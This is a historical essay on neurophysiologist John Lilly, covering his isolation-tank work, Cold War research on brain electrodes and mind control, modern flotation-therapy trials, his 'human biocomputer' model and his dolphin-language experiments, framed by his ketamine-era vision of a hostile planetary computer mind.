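# John Lilly's human biocomputer and his warning about a solid-state intelligence

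## Who John Lilly was and how his story is known

In the 1970s the American neurophysiologist John C. Lilly was floating in a dark tank of water, under the anaesthetic ketamine, when he received what he took for a message from elsewhere in the galaxy. According to the message, the computers that people were building would join into one planetary mind, strip the Earth of its air and water, and end organic life. Lilly understood it as a warning, and by his own account he later called the White House to pass it on to the President.

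Lilly (1915–2001) had by then spent years on orthodox brain research and another decade trying to talk with dolphins. He is best known for the dolphin work and for the isolation tank, a dark, quiet tank of water near skin temperature in which a person floats with almost no sensory input. His background bears on the warning because he used computers in his laboratory and thought of the brain as one. Nearly all the evidence about his ketamine years comes from a single, very odd book that he wrote himself.

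### A career in science and out of it

Lilly grew up in St Paul, Minnesota, where his father ran a bank, and family money supported his research for the rest of his life. He entered the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) planning to study physics. In 1934 he read Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a state that keeps its citizens content with drugs and conditioning, and later credited it with turning him towards biology. After graduating in 1938, he studied medicine, first at Dartmouth and then at the University of Pennsylvania, which offered better chances for research. He received his medical degree in 1942, spent the war studying the physiology of high-altitude flight, and then trained as a psychoanalyst while researching the brain's electrical activity.

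The historian Charlie Williams (2019), in *On ‘modified human agents’*, traces the next stage of Lilly's career through his papers at Stanford University and the files of the Rockefeller Foundation. At Pennsylvania, Lilly learned to place 25 electrodes in the cortex of an awake monkey. An amplifier fed each electrode's signal to a separate lamp, which brightened and dimmed with the voltage, and a film camera could record the shifting pattern. Lilly called the apparatus the bavatron. He eventually wanted 1,000 electrodes, which he hoped would be enough to match brain activity with behaviour and inner experience. In April 1952 the director of the new National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the US government's centre for psychiatric research, suggested that he apply to head a section there, with about $50,000 a year for research. Lilly replied with plans that would cost closer to $100,000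 a year for ten years. He took the post and built the first isolation tank in 1954.

The dolphin researcher Louis Herman, who had little patience with Lilly's speculation, wrote in his obituary *John Lilly* (The Independent, 2001) that floating in the isolation tank made Lilly wonder about animals that spend their whole lives in water. Lilly left NIMH in 1958 and founded the Communication Research Institute, with an office in Miami and laboratories on St Thomas in the Virgin Islands. Clarke (2014), in *John Lilly, The Mind of the Dolphin, and Communication Out of Bounds*, describes the institute's aim as a full exchange of abstract language with another species. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2001) reported that Lilly worked under a grant from the Office of Naval Research from 1959. John Shiga, in *Of Other Networks*, regards the institute as the most visible part of a wider effort to bring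 dolphins into naval operations.

Lilly and his co-workers published papers showing that dolphins could mimic the sounds of human speech, but the dolphins never learned to converse. Herman judged that the attempt to teach them language had ended without significant success, and he quoted the biologist E. O. Wilson, who called Lilly's books "misleading to the point of irresponsibility".

By 1964 Lilly was experimenting on himself with LSD, which some observers regarded as his first step "off the deep end", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dr. John Lilly, 86; Pioneered Study of Dolphin Intellect*. He closed the dolphin laboratory in 1968, while his second marriage was failing. After a few months at a psychiatric research institute, he went west to the Esalen Institute at Big Sur, California, a residential centre where psychologists, artists and spiritual teachers ran workshops on what they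 called human potential. *John C. Lilly*, a fellowship record at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), links him with Esalen in 1969–70. He then spent eight months in Chile with an esoteric school in the town of Arica. After returning to the United States he met Antonietta (Toni) Oshman, who became his third wife, and from about 1971 they lived at Malibu, outside Los Angeles. They built several tanks there and taught visitors to use them. Lilly carried out his ketamine experiments during the Malibu years.

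Lilly later returned to working with dolphins. In 1980 he and a group of computer scientists designed a system called Janus, which they hoped people and dolphins could use to work out a shared code, but this effort failed too. Toni died in 1986. Lilly moved to Maui, Hawaii, in 1992 and died in Los Angeles on 30 September 2001. Jennifer Yankee Caulfield, who had worked on the computer project, told Bridges (2001) in *Dr. John C. Lilly, championed study of interspecies communication* that some people thought he was brilliant, others thought he was insane, and she thought he was a little of both.

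### Computers, cybernetics and two drugs

"Solid-state" was a common engineering term in Lilly's day. The first electronic computers, in the 1940s, switched currents on and off with vacuum tubes, glass bulbs in which electrons flowed from a heated wire across a vacuum. Tubes ran hot and burned out. A transistor does the same switching inside a piece of semiconductor, a material such as silicon whose ability to carry current changes with a small applied voltage. It is called solid-state because the current never leaves the solid. By about 1960 manufacturers were building computers from transistors. During the 1960s they learned to put many transistors on one silicon chip, and in 1971 Intel began selling a complete processor on a single chip.

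The large computers of the period still filled cabinets or whole rooms, and their owners kept them in cooled, filtered, fairly dry air. They were also slow. In *The Scientist*, Lilly (1997) gives as one reason for closing his dolphin laboratory that converting dolphin sounds to human pitch and speed would have required computers perhaps ten times as fast as any he could get. He went on using computers for years. The Online Archive of California's *Preliminary Guide to the John C. Lilly papers M0786* lists manuals for the PDP-11, a popular laboratory computer of the 1970s, and for the Apple II. These machines ran programs that people wrote for them, and computers with purposes of their own existed only in theory and fiction.

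Lilly was interested in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a set point, and turns the heating on or off to reduce the difference. A hand reaching for a cup corrects itself in the same way. Because feedback describes nerves and wires equally well, people trained in cybernetics could talk about a brain, a computer and a military command as systems of one type, and Lilly readily did. In *The Mind of the Dolphin*, as Clarke shows, he treated the large brain as a computer that builds models of other minds, with some regions wired for fixed tasks and much of the rest open to programming. Heinz von Foerster, who directed the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois and became a leading figure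 in cybernetics, wrote to him in October 1967 of his "perpetual admiration" for this work. This view of the brain gives no reason in principle to deny that silicon could think, and Lilly never denied it.

LSD, or lysergic acid diethylamide, is a synthetic drug that the Swiss chemist Albert Hofmann first made in 1938. About a ten-thousandth of a gram is enough to change perception, thought and the sense of self for eight to twelve hours. American psychiatrists could study it legally in the 1950s and early 1960s. Colleagues at NIMH introduced Lilly to it, according to the New York Times' *John C. Lilly Dies at 86* (2001).

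Ketamine is an anaesthetic that chemists first made in 1962 and US regulators approved in 1970. A surgical dose causes unconsciousness, while a smaller one detaches people from their bodies and surroundings, often with visions that seem entirely real. After an injection, the main effects pass within about an hour, which makes it easy to take again, and repeated use can lead to dependence. In his writing, Lilly disguised the drug as "Vitamin K", or simply "K".

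### The books

Lilly became known to general readers through *Man and Dolphin* (1961) and *The Mind of the Dolphin* (1967). The warning and the ideas behind it appear in five later books.

*Programming and Metaprogramming in the Human Biocomputer* sets out Lilly's model of the brain as a computer and reports what he did with that model under LSD. Bibliographies give different dates for it because it circulated long before a commercial publisher took it. Lilly finished it in 1967, and it circulated as a research report that year and the next. Williams writes that Lilly's scientific peers received it badly and that he lost some of his funding because of it. Then the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a mail-order handbook for the counterculture, reviewed it favourably and sold 300 mimeographed copies. The catalogue's editor, Stewart Brand, printed a larger batch on newsprint, and the standard edition followed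 in 1972.

*The Center of the Cyclone* also appeared in 1972 and is the easier introduction, a personal account of the tank, LSD, Esalen and Chile. *Simulations of God* (1975), subtitled *The Science of Belief*, is about the pictures of reality and of God that people construct. Lilly wrote *The Dyadic Cyclone* (1976) with Toni, about their life as a couple. It also contains his rules for dealing with ECCO, the Earth Coincidence Control Office, his name for beings he believed arranged the long-term coincidences of human life.

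*The Scientist* came out in 1978. It runs from before his birth to the late 1970s, and it holds the account of the machine message on which later retellings draw. Lippincott published it in hardcover as *A Novel Autobiography*, a subtitle that could mean either a new kind of autobiography or one that was partly a novel. A mass-market paperback from Bantam followed. In 1988 a small Californian press, Ronin, reissued the book as *A Metaphysical Autobiography*, with a foreword by Timothy Leary, the psychologist and campaigner for psychedelic drugs. Ronin's editors also added what they called "bubbles" of consensus reality, photographs and short texts about Lilly's public life set into the narrative. (Consensus reality is Lilly's phrase for the world as other people agree it to be.)

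Lilly wrote a new introduction, dated August 1996, for the third edition, published in 1997. In it he says outright that the Vitamin K of the second edition was ketamine. Neither he nor the editors mention rewriting the story itself, and the changes they announce are all to the material around it.

### How far *The Scientist* can be trusted

Much of the book is in the third person, about a man called John. It opens with a "Starmaker" creating the universe. A Being then looks over the galaxies, chooses the Earth, and picks the sperm and egg from which it will grow into John Lilly. Three times the narrative stops for a conference of Three Beings, written as dialogue in a play. They discuss their "agent" on Earth and the coincidences they plan to arrange for him. Lilly cannot have witnessed these conferences in any ordinary sense, but the book does not distinguish them from its scenes in hospitals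 and airports.

In a notice to the reader, on pages 13 and 14 of the 1997 edition, Lilly explains that he chose these forms so that he could describe certain events, some involving powerful people in organisations he had served, without endangering himself or his friends. He adds that readers may treat the book as fiction if that feels safer, or assume there is something deeper in it if they sense that. This leaves readers unable to tell a disguised fact from a faithfully reported vision or an invention.

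Lilly's condition at the time also makes his account harder to rely on. Williams says he wrote the first edition during a long period of ketamine use. Lilly describes noticing a broken shelf beside his bed and learning from Toni that he had fallen on it the night before, which he did not remember. But he also says he dictated the machine message as soon as he climbed out of the tank. If so, the printed version may be based on a record made within minutes, though only the tape or a transcript could show how much he composed later. He also thanks three people for turning his manuscript into a "more monolithic" and more readable book, so some of its smoothness is due to them.

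Lilly's frankness about drugs makes his account more credible. He would probably not have included his collapse at an airport or his time in psychiatric wards if he were trying to improve his reputation. He was less frank about the military. In his memoirs, he presents himself as a scientist who resisted the intelligence services, and he describes a 1959 talk at the Pentagon on controlling animals through electrodes in the brain. Williams found a matching paper in the archive. He also found a paper, addressed to an intelligence committee, on controlling human beings by such means, which Lilly left out of his memoirs.

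Accounts of why the dolphin laboratory closed differ in emphasis. In *The Scientist*, Lilly gives several reasons for closing it, including slow computers and his changed feelings about the animals, and says he preferred closing it to running it on a smaller budget. Herman, in The Independent, emphasizes failure and a last attempt in 1968 to communicate with the dolphins by giving them LSD, after which several died. He cites Lilly's own *The Center of the Cyclone* for this. Herman also dates *The Scientist* to 1967, which is eleven years too early.

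The memoir's account of the years up to 1958 holds up fairly well, since letters in the archives confirm the outline of Lilly's move to NIMH. The ketamine period is harder to verify, though some details can be checked. Lilly mentions the comet Kohoutek, visible around the turn of 1974, and a call to President Ford, who took office that August, so the events must span much of that year. The friend he calls Craig, who gave him his first injections, was a real doctor named Craig Enright. The "Dr. Jolly W." who admits him to a psychiatric institute is almost certainly Louis J. West, a prominent Los Angeles psychiatrist whom colleagues called Jolly and whom Lilly names in his acknowledgments. Lilly also describes meetings with a group of young physicians, and the guide at the Online Archive of California lists folders for an "M.D. workshop" in December 1973 and another in February 1974.

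Beyond that, the story rests mostly on Lilly's word. The Los Angeles Times reports that he nearly drowned in a hot tub after taking ketamine, but its source is *John Lilly, So Far*, a 1990 biography that he co-wrote. The only witness he gives for the White House call is a young psychiatrist he identifies only as Michael. No folder title in the Stanford guide's lists of correspondence and research files points to that call or to the New York hospital where Lilly says he ended up soon afterwards. Folder titles are a weak test, because a letter can be in any file and Lilly did not always want records kept. He writes that when he walked out of a private psychiatric hospital in California, he asked the staff not to record his arrival or departure.

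## The isolation tank and Cold War research on controlling minds

Lilly went to NIMH with a plan he had told only to his psychoanalyst, Robert Waelder. He wanted to put tens of thousands of electrodes, or even a million, into his own brain and record its electrical activity while he did something. Later he would play the recording back through the same electrodes to see whether he repeated the action and relived the experience. He hoped this would settle whether brain activity alone produces the mind or something beyond the brain also contributes. In Lilly's account in *The Scientist*, Waelder asked which organisation could develop such a machine without misusing it. Lilly replied that governments and corporations alike would misuse it, but he still meant to go ahead.

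### Electrodes in monkeys

Lilly began the recording half of the plan with the bavatron and its lamps. In a letter that Williams found in the Rockefeller files, he compared himself to the astronomers who first looked through a crude telescope. Playing signals back into the brain was harder, because a current that flows only one way pushes charged particles through the tissue and injures the cells. Lilly therefore used pairs of pulses, each pulse lasting about thirty millionths of a second, with the second pushing the particles back the way they came. He stimulated the cortex of one macaque with this current through 610 electrodes and found that stimulating any part of the cortex moved some muscle.

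To reach deeper regions of a monkey's brain without removing bone, Lilly hammered short lengths of hypodermic tubing through the scalp into the skull and left them there. Months later he could feel for a tube with a finger and slide an electrode down it, a millimetre at a time. According to Lilly, the monkeys needed no anaesthetic and felt only a needle prick. He came to see the ease of the method as a danger, because someone could use it on a person and leave hardly a mark.

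James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, had discovered that a rat would keep pressing a lever to stimulate certain parts of its own brain, without stopping for food, water or rest. Lilly looked for similar places in the brains of monkeys. He restrained each animal in a chair and gave it switches that controlled the current. He called a site a "start" zone if the monkey learned to turn the current on, and a "stop" zone if it learned to turn the current off. He preferred these names to the psychologists' "positive" and "negative" reinforcement because they described only what the animal did with the switch.

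One male monkey with an electrode in a region that produced orgasm stimulated itself every three minutes for sixteen hours, slept for eight, and began again. When Lilly's apparatus stimulated a stop zone every three minutes, day and night, the monkey switched the current off each time until it was too sick to push the switch. Stimulating a start zone reversed the decline. Lilly mapped as many as 600 sites in a single brain, and he showed films of the work at scientific meetings.

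### An unused Navy tank

The tank grew out of a disagreement among neurophysiologists about what keeps a brain awake. Some thought consciousness depends on a stream of signals from the senses, so that a brain without them falls asleep. Others thought brain cells keep up their own rhythms without such signals. The historian Mathias connects Lilly's experiment with research on the *encéphale isolé*, an animal brain that experimenters cut off from its body by severing the brainstem. Lilly wanted to isolate a human brain as far as he could without cutting any nerves.

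Lilly reasoned that water could support the whole body evenly and, at the right temperature, carry away exactly as much heat as the body gave off. A bed in a dark, soundproof room would also remove most light and sound, but the mattress would press on the body and slow the blood on the underside until the sleeper had to turn over, and air would cool any uncovered skin.

Lilly took the idea to Heinz Specht, a physiologist at a neighbouring institute, who had a suitable unused tank. It dated from a wartime Navy project on the metabolism of underwater swimmers and was already inside a soundproof chamber. Lilly later counted this luck as an early case of the "coincidence control" that he attributed to ECCO.

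Breathing was the main difficulty, because in this first version the subject's head was under water. Mathias describes an aviation mask smeared with tar. Lilly recalls trying Navy diving masks, all of which began to hurt after about half an hour, and then moulding his own latex hood. It covered the whole head, sealed at the neck and had no eye holes. A valve from a photographic darkroom kept the tap water running through the tank at 93 degrees Fahrenheit (34°C), and strips of surgical rubber held up his arms and legs. He began proper experiments in late 1954.

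Lilly stayed awake and decided within a few hours that he had proved the second theory right, though he had little evidence. In his chapter of *Manipulation of Human Behaviour*, the psychologist Kubzansky (1961) counted two subjects in Lilly's study, who had stayed in the water for up to three hours after a series of training sessions. Kubzansky also pointed out that nobody can remove all sensation from a conscious person. A defender of the first theory could therefore argue that the sensation of breathing through a tube had kept Lilly awake.

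By then Lilly was more interested in what else happened in the tank. He writes that two hours there rested him as well as eight hours in bed. He had waking dreams so vivid that he could have mistaken them for outside events. He also felt the presence of people he knew to be far away, and of strange beings he had never met. At the time he believed that the mind was wholly inside the brain, and he could not explain these presences. He says that in his last session at NIMH, in 1958, he left his body and met two of the Beings who later appear in his book as the staff of ECCO.

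Lilly recalled meeting such beings before he took any drug in the tank, but the evidence for this comes from a memoir he wrote some twenty years later. Colleagues had suggested that he try LSD there, and he had refused because he first wanted to know what isolation did by itself. In his papers of the 1950s, including *Mental effects of reduction of ordinary levels of physical stimuli* (1956), which he gave to a psychiatric symposium, he reported only his milder experiences because he feared colleagues would question his sanity. Of the first two psychiatrists who tried the tank, one floated for two hours, reported that nothing had happened and never came back, while the other was so enthusiastic that he later built his own tank.

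### Goggles and ghost stories at McGill

In 1952, before he built his isolation tank, Lilly visited McGill and was allowed to see a classified isolation experiment by the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb had proposed it at a secret meeting in a Montreal hotel, where defence and intelligence officials were discussing brainwashing, then a new word for the methods Chinese and Soviet interrogators supposedly used to change their prisoners' beliefs. According to Canada's History, two official CIA representatives attended. The Canadian Defence Research Board gave Hebb a secret grant, and copies of his results went to the CIA and all three branches of the US military.

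Twenty-two male students took part in the version Kubzansky reviewed. Each lay in a small cubicle, wearing translucent goggles that let in light but no shapes. Cardboard tubes and gloves dulled his sense of touch, and a steady noise masked all other sounds. Someone fed him and took him to the toilet, but otherwise he stayed there for up to three days. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* reported that the students earned $20 a day and the research would help radar operators who stared at unchanging screens and drivers who grew drowsy on long highways. But Hebb had told the meeting in Montreal that isolation might also make people receptive to "the implantation of new or different ideas".

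*The pathology of boredom* (Heron, 1957) reported that the students showed impaired thinking, childish emotional responses, disturbed vision, hallucinations and changes in brain waves. Hebb's team also offered them recordings that argued for the existence of ghosts and other paranormal phenomena. Williams quotes the researchers as saying that only this propaganda had effects that seemed to outlast the experiment. Two weeks later, unlike the control subjects, some of the students were borrowing library books on mind-reading and psychical research. Some said they were afraid of ghosts at night, and one had tried to use telepathy at poker.

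This is evidence that isolation can give a message a lasting effect, though the change was modest. Frightening a student with ghost stories is much easier than turning a soldier against his country, and borrowing a book on telepathy may show only curiosity.

Hebb's students had a far worse time than Lilly did, and the water is only one possible reason. Lilly reduced light, sound and touch as far as he could, while Hebb kept them at near-normal levels but removed their patterns. Hebb's students also stayed for days, while Lilly stayed for hours. Lilly had designed the experiment himself, knew what to expect and could get out whenever he liked.

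### "You can break anybody"

The public learned of a link between the tank and brainwashing from Lilly's director, Robert Felix, the head of NIMH, who described the experiments to Congress on 14 April 1956. Felix said that the tank was pleasant and relaxing at first, but that after an hour or two a person's thoughts began to go round and round. If the person was isolated until thoroughly disoriented and then fed chosen information, he would begin to treat it as his own reasoning. Felix said "you can break anybody with this," whatever their background or indoctrination.

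Felix's claims went far beyond the evidence. Lilly had published on a couple of willing subjects who came out rested, and the McGill results concerned belief in ghosts. The experience of prisoners gave better grounds for worry. Kubzansky accepted that solitary confinement in bare surroundings made prisoners more open to an interrogator's influence, but noted that the technique came from the practical knowledge of police and soldiers, not from laboratories.

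The New York Times reported the testimony the next day, and a British screenwriter turned the idea into the film *The Mind Benders* (1963). Lilly wrote to Hebb and Olds to apologise for the publicity. Hebb told him to relax, writing that the research could protect the public only if the public knew about it. He was glad to have it in the open, since secrecy had restricted him.

Military researchers were also beginning to study isolation. In *A Preliminary Study of the Effects of Controlled Isolation*, Myers, Forbes and colleagues described work they had reported to their military sponsor by February 1957. They named Hebb's experiments and Lilly's "adventurous introspective observations" in the tank as its two forerunners.

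### The paper for "intelligence committee D"

Lilly went further than Felix in "Special Considerations of Modified Human Agents as Reconnaissance and Intelligence Devices", the undated paper that Williams found at Stanford. He begins by treating a spy as an information system that collects, stores and reads out data. Whoever runs the spy wants to control what goes in, how the spy interprets it and what comes out. Lilly offers three ways to do this.

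The simplest method is isolation. Lilly writes that when a group keeps a person alone for long enough, that person absorbs selected messages in a way that can deeply influence later thought and behaviour. He suggests automating the process by playing emotionally important statements on a tape loop, an idea he took from Ewen Cameron, a McGill psychiatrist whose experiments on patients later became notorious.

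The second is electrical stimulation of the start and stop zones, through electrodes that could be implanted covertly. Lilly says it could produce states including terror, pain, nausea, sexual pleasure, trance and coma. He thinks that if an interrogation team combined it with isolation, even the strongest personalities would probably give way within a few hours.

The third is the plan he had confided to Waelder, now applied to another person's brain. With enough electrodes, an operator could send recorded patterns of activity into a person's brain and control their thoughts from moment to moment. If current theory was right, this would lead to "master-slave controls directly of one brain over another". Lilly adds that only experiment could show how much control was possible, and ends by calling the military uses obvious.

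Lilly's evidence for these methods was uneven. He had shown that electric current in the right part of a monkey's brain could drive it to work a switch for most of the day. But he had never put a thought into any brain, and he could not learn how to create one from the bavatron's 25 lamps. Nothing in Williams's account suggests that the committee acted on the paper. The paper shows what Lilly thought the technology was for, and Williams connects it with Lilly's later fear of machines that control people.

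### Lilly's version

*The Scientist* gives a very different account. Lilly writes that when the intelligence services asked him for a briefing on brain electrodes, he agreed on condition that the meeting would not be secret, everything he said would be unclassified, he could write about it later, and any films he showed would be open to all. About thirty people came, half of them in uniform. After his hour-long presentation, only one of them spoke, asking what medical uses the electrodes had in human patients. Lilly answered that they might help with severe epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. He left convinced that he had described the most powerful brainwashing method yet devised.

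Next a man from the Sandia Corporation, which developed atomic weapons, asked to learn the technique. Lilly let him film an operation on a dolphin after he promised to keep the film unclassified, but Sandia classified it top secret. According to Lilly, the same man later showed a Pentagon audience a mule that crossed mountains in a straight line, because a compass wired to electrodes in its brain triggered reward when it stayed on course and punishment when it strayed. Lilly concluded that the mule would carry a small atomic bomb. By his account, episodes like these persuaded him to give up brain electrodes. Army researchers had also asked whether the tank could change a prisoner's beliefs, and he decided he could no longer work for the government.

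Popular accounts have largely accepted this story. The Pennsylvania Gazette, for example, writes that Lilly "rejected government involvement" in his research on brain stimulation. Williams is more doubtful, and evidence in the archive supports his doubt. He describes the paper on human agents as classified, which is hard to reconcile with Lilly's insistence on openness. The paper is undated, so Lilly could have written it first and changed his mind later. But he had left NIMH by the time he spoke at the Pentagon in 1959, and in the matching paper he still recommends "push-button" control of pleasure, fear and pain. He adds that dolphins would be very helpful as covert agents if they could be persuaded to take America's side. By then he needed money for his dolphin institute, and the Navy was a likely source.

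Lilly may sincerely have disliked secrecy and feared misuse, but he was also willing to advertise the military value of his work to people who might pay for it.

### Giving the subject control

The psychiatrist Jay Shurley joined NIMH in 1956 and set about improving the mask and the temperature control. He was soon as keen on the tank as Lilly, and wrote in his diary that three days in it might be worth three years of psychoanalysis. Together they worked out rules for using it and set them out in a 1960 paper.

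A newcomer learned the method in three stages. He first floated as the subject of someone else's session, then served as "safety man", watching over another person, and finally floated as his own observer. The subject chose when a session began and ended. He also decided whether to tell anyone what had happened to him, and the safety man was not to pry, even if invited.

Lilly and Shurley's scientific reason for this was that people notice and remember more of their inner experience when they are not guarding it from an observer. But as Williams points out, the rules also reversed the arrangement Felix had described to Congress, in which the captor decides when the prisoner can leave and supplies the only information he receives. Under the new rules, the floater decided when to leave and nobody supplied him with information, so the darkness and silence gave no one power over him.

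Under the protocol, the subject was also the observer and could keep his results private for ever, so no one else could check them. Shurley went to the University of Oklahoma in 1957 and tested about 300 people in a tank there, including potential astronauts and skin divers, while Lilly mostly continued to experiment on himself.

### What flotation trials find now

People who float today lie on their backs with their faces out of the water. The pools in *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST* (Garland, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) were about 28 centimetres deep, and each held more than 800 kilograms of Epsom salt, which made the water dense enough to support the body without effort. REST stands for reduced environmental stimulation therapy.

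Garland and colleagues tested whether anxious and depressed patients could float repeatedly without harm. They divided 75 adults into three equal groups and offered each person six sessions. One group floated for an hour a week, another chose its own timetable, and the third lay in a reclining chair in a dim, quiet room. The two floating groups completed 85 and 89 per cent of their sessions, and the chair group 74 per cent. The team recorded no serious adverse events from any of the treatments. Hallucinations were rare and mostly consisted of colours and shapes. The trial was too small and had the wrong design to establish whether floating relieves anxiety or depression.

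Choquette, Garland and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced Environmental Stimulation Therapy (REST) in methamphetamine use disorder*, came closer to testing benefits. They assigned 75 people in treatment for methamphetamine addiction to one session in a pool and one in a chair, in random order, and 58 completed both. Average anxiety fell by about six points on a scale from 20 to 80 after either session, and craving also fell after both. Only the pool improved positive mood and made people more aware of sensations inside their bodies. Most of the calming effect may therefore come from an hour's rest in a quiet place. The study had no group that received neither treatment, so the researchers could not rule out that people felt better because they expected to.

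Lilly's stranger reports also have some support. *Induction of altered states of consciousness during Floatation-REST* (2024) compared an hour of floating with an hour on a waterbed. Floating produced more of a dreamlike state in which people lost track of time and of where their bodies ended. But about 70 per cent of the participants had contemplative experiences at least once a month, which may have made such states easier to reach. They also wore clothes on the waterbed but not in the pool. The researchers excluded only three people for sleeping through much of a session, which fits Lilly's first finding that a brain can stay awake with very little to sense.

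*The micro-phenomenology of Floatation-REST* (2026) summarises earlier research reporting reduced muscle pain, milder symptoms of generalised anxiety, and, in an early trial with anorexia patients, improved anxiety and body image. Neither Garland's team nor Choquette's tested whether floating makes people easier to persuade, so their results neither support nor contradict Felix's claim.

Garland and colleagues mention several deaths in tanks at commercial float centres, which reports linked to alcohol or ketamine. Before every session, they tested participants' breath for alcohol and their urine for ketamine.

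## The brain as a programmable computer, and the LSD sessions that tested the idea

Lilly and Shurley's rules let a floater keep his experiences to himself, so nobody could tell him when he was mistaken about them. Lilly hoped to become his own critic with the help of computer design, which the biophysicist Britton Chance had introduced him to in 1949. In *Programming and Metaprogramming in the Human Biocomputer*, Lilly (1967) described the brain as a living computer and the mind as its software. On this view, a person could deliberately install a belief, observe its effects and then remove it. Lilly tried this on himself in the mid-1960s while on LSD in a tank of warm seawater.

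Lilly took his definition of a computer from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. For Ashby, a general-purpose computer is a machine whose operator can prescribe, for any internal state and any input, which state comes next. Ashby thought this idea had largely solved the behavioural side of the problem of the brain, and he left the subjective side, which interested Lilly, to the next generation.

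### Ten levels

Lilly defined the brain as the visible, touchable structure and the mind as the sum of the brain's programs, including those a person never notices. The ladder in his 1987 edition has the outside world at the bottom.

| Level | Name | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| X | Supra-species metaprogram | Whatever lies beyond metaprogramming |
| IX | Supraself metaprograms | Controls that seem to come from above the self |
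| VIII | Self-metaprogrammer | The aware "I" that revises metaprograms |
| VII | Metaprograms | Instructions that control sets of programs |
| VI | Programs | Detailed instructions for doing something |
| V | Subroutines | The small steps that make up a program |
| IV | Brain activity | Chemical changes, nerve signals and blood flow |
| III | Brain | Nerve cells, supporting cells and blood vessels |
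| II | Body | Senses, muscles and circulation |
| I | External reality | The physical and chemical world |

All the levels influence one another. The self-metaprogrammer is "I" when it acts and "me" when something acts on it. Lilly thought most people have several of these controllers, which take turns or share the work, and he recommended putting one in charge. A supraself metaprogram may appear to a person as a being, as a network that carries information, or as a journey to other worlds. Someone who merges all such controls into one may call the result God. Lilly doubted that people were ready to do this and get a result that matched reality. Above Level X he wrote "unknown", partly to show that he accepted no dogma without testable evidence.

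Suppose a dog bites a small girl. The dog belongs to Level I, and her torn skin and racing heart belong to Level II. The bite sets off activity in her brain (Levels III and IV), and she acquires a program to get away when a dog appears. The program calls subroutines such as stiffening, backing off and shouting for her mother. She soon also acquires a metaprogram to avoid any place where she might meet a dog, which governs her route to school and which friends she visits.

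Twenty years later she notices the pattern and decides to spend an hour each week with a neighbour's elderly spaniel. That decision is the self-metaprogrammer's work. She may find it hard to carry out if her family saw the world as dangerous when she was growing up, because that view is a supraself metaprogram and she may never have thought of it as something she could change. Lilly would have expected the original program to be hard to change too. He wrote that the most stubborn programs are those a child writes hurriedly, in an emergency, to survive.

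Lilly also reasoned that the fractions of the brain devoted to different programs add up to one at any moment, so a person who devotes more of it to vivid inner images has less left for watching traffic. He thought this was why adults teach small children not to hallucinate. In his view it also explained the tank's effect, since a person floating there has no traffic to watch and barely has to hold himself up, which leaves more of the brain for inner images.

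### Learning to learn

According to Lilly, genes supply nearly all the programs in simple animals. The cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, let animals learn new ones. Over millions of years the cortex grew to a critical size, with enough good connections for an animal to learn how to learn. A child who memorises a poem has gained a program, and if she works out a way of memorising any poem, she has gained a metaprogram. Lilly believed that language, mathematics, art and politics all followed from learning how to learn, which no computer of 1972 could do without a human programmer.

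Lilly gave no figure for the critical size in his preface, but an older experiment suggests that it cannot be very large. In *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949), the psychologist Harry Harlow described giving rhesus monkeys hundreds of puzzles in which one of two objects had food under it. At first they learned each puzzle slowly. By the end, a monkey that had looked under one unfamiliar object nearly always chose correctly on its next turn. Harlow called this learning how to learn, and the monkeys did it with brains that weigh less than a tenth as much as a human's.

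Lilly tied metaprogramming to symbols and language, so he could have answered that he meant something richer. But then his only evidence for the threshold would be that humans have a large cortex and also talk. To test the threshold, he needed another animal with a brain at least as big.

### Peter's English lessons

Lilly put the weight of a dolphin's brain at about 1,800 grams and a human's at about 1,400. If language depended on brain size, dolphins ought to be capable of it. The historian Benjamin Breen told Michigan Public (2024) that NASA and the US Navy both funded the laboratory on St Thomas, and that Lilly invited the anthropologist Gregory Bateson to join him there. Lilly's work also appealed to people who hoped to hear from other planets. In 1966 he published part of his chapter on dolphins in an engineering magazine under the title "Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence".

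Margaret Howe, later Margaret Howe Lovatt, had left university after a year and was working at a hotel on the island. In Radiolab's *Hello* (2014), she recalls that she went to the laboratory because people told her to stay away. She noticed that the staff talked all day about how clever the dolphins were and then drove home, and she volunteered to stay the night.

Howe began with a trial week in sixteen inches of water. The laboratory then flooded an apartment for her and a young male dolphin called Peter. She slept on a platform just above the surface, typed her notes on a board that hung from the ceiling, and cut her hair short because it was always wet. Radiolab says they spent about nine months together, while Popular Science's *When NASA Paid Researchers To Learn To Talk To Dolphins* gives six months in 1965.

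Howe's task was to teach Peter English. Dolphins make sounds in air through the blowhole, so consonants are hard for them. Howe first had to stop Peter from drowning her out. He learned to wait his turn and to copy only the words she wanted, not her instructions. She thought a parrot would have repeated both. He made the "m" in "Margaret" by rolling over until the water muffled his blowhole. She says he practised alone in front of a mirror, without being rewarded with fish.

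This is good evidence that Peter could imitate sounds and liked doing it, but imitating sounds is not the same as using language. Even Howe did not know whether he understood that "Margaret" was her name. According to Radiolab, the experiment produced no scientific papers.

Visitors had different doubts. In *Tripping on LSD at the Dolphin Research Lab*, a book extract published in Bunk, Breen describes the astronomer Carl Sagan scratching the belly of a dolphin called Elvar. When Sagan stopped, Elvar leapt up and shrieked something that sounded like "More!" Sagan ran to tell Lilly, who replied that this was one of the words Elvar knew. Sagan later compared notes with the astronomer Frank Drake. Both were used to looking for signals in radio noise, and they suspected that Lilly was keeping only the sounds that resembled English. The computer pioneer Ted Nelson, who also worked at the institute,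 called Lilly both brilliant and a con man, and Bunk reports that the dolphins there kept dying.

### LSD for dolphins

Lilly gave some of the dolphins LSD, at first to find out whether it would stop their breathing, as barbiturates did. *Dolphin-Human Relation and LSD 25*, his talk to therapists who used the drug on patients, describes injecting a 400-pound dolphin with 100 micrograms, less than half as much per pound as a person given the same dose would get. Its breathing rate rose by half, then peaked at four times normal. Lilly reported this as an effect of LSD before running any controls. He later realised that the animal had been frightened by lying out of water and was in pain from pressure sores.

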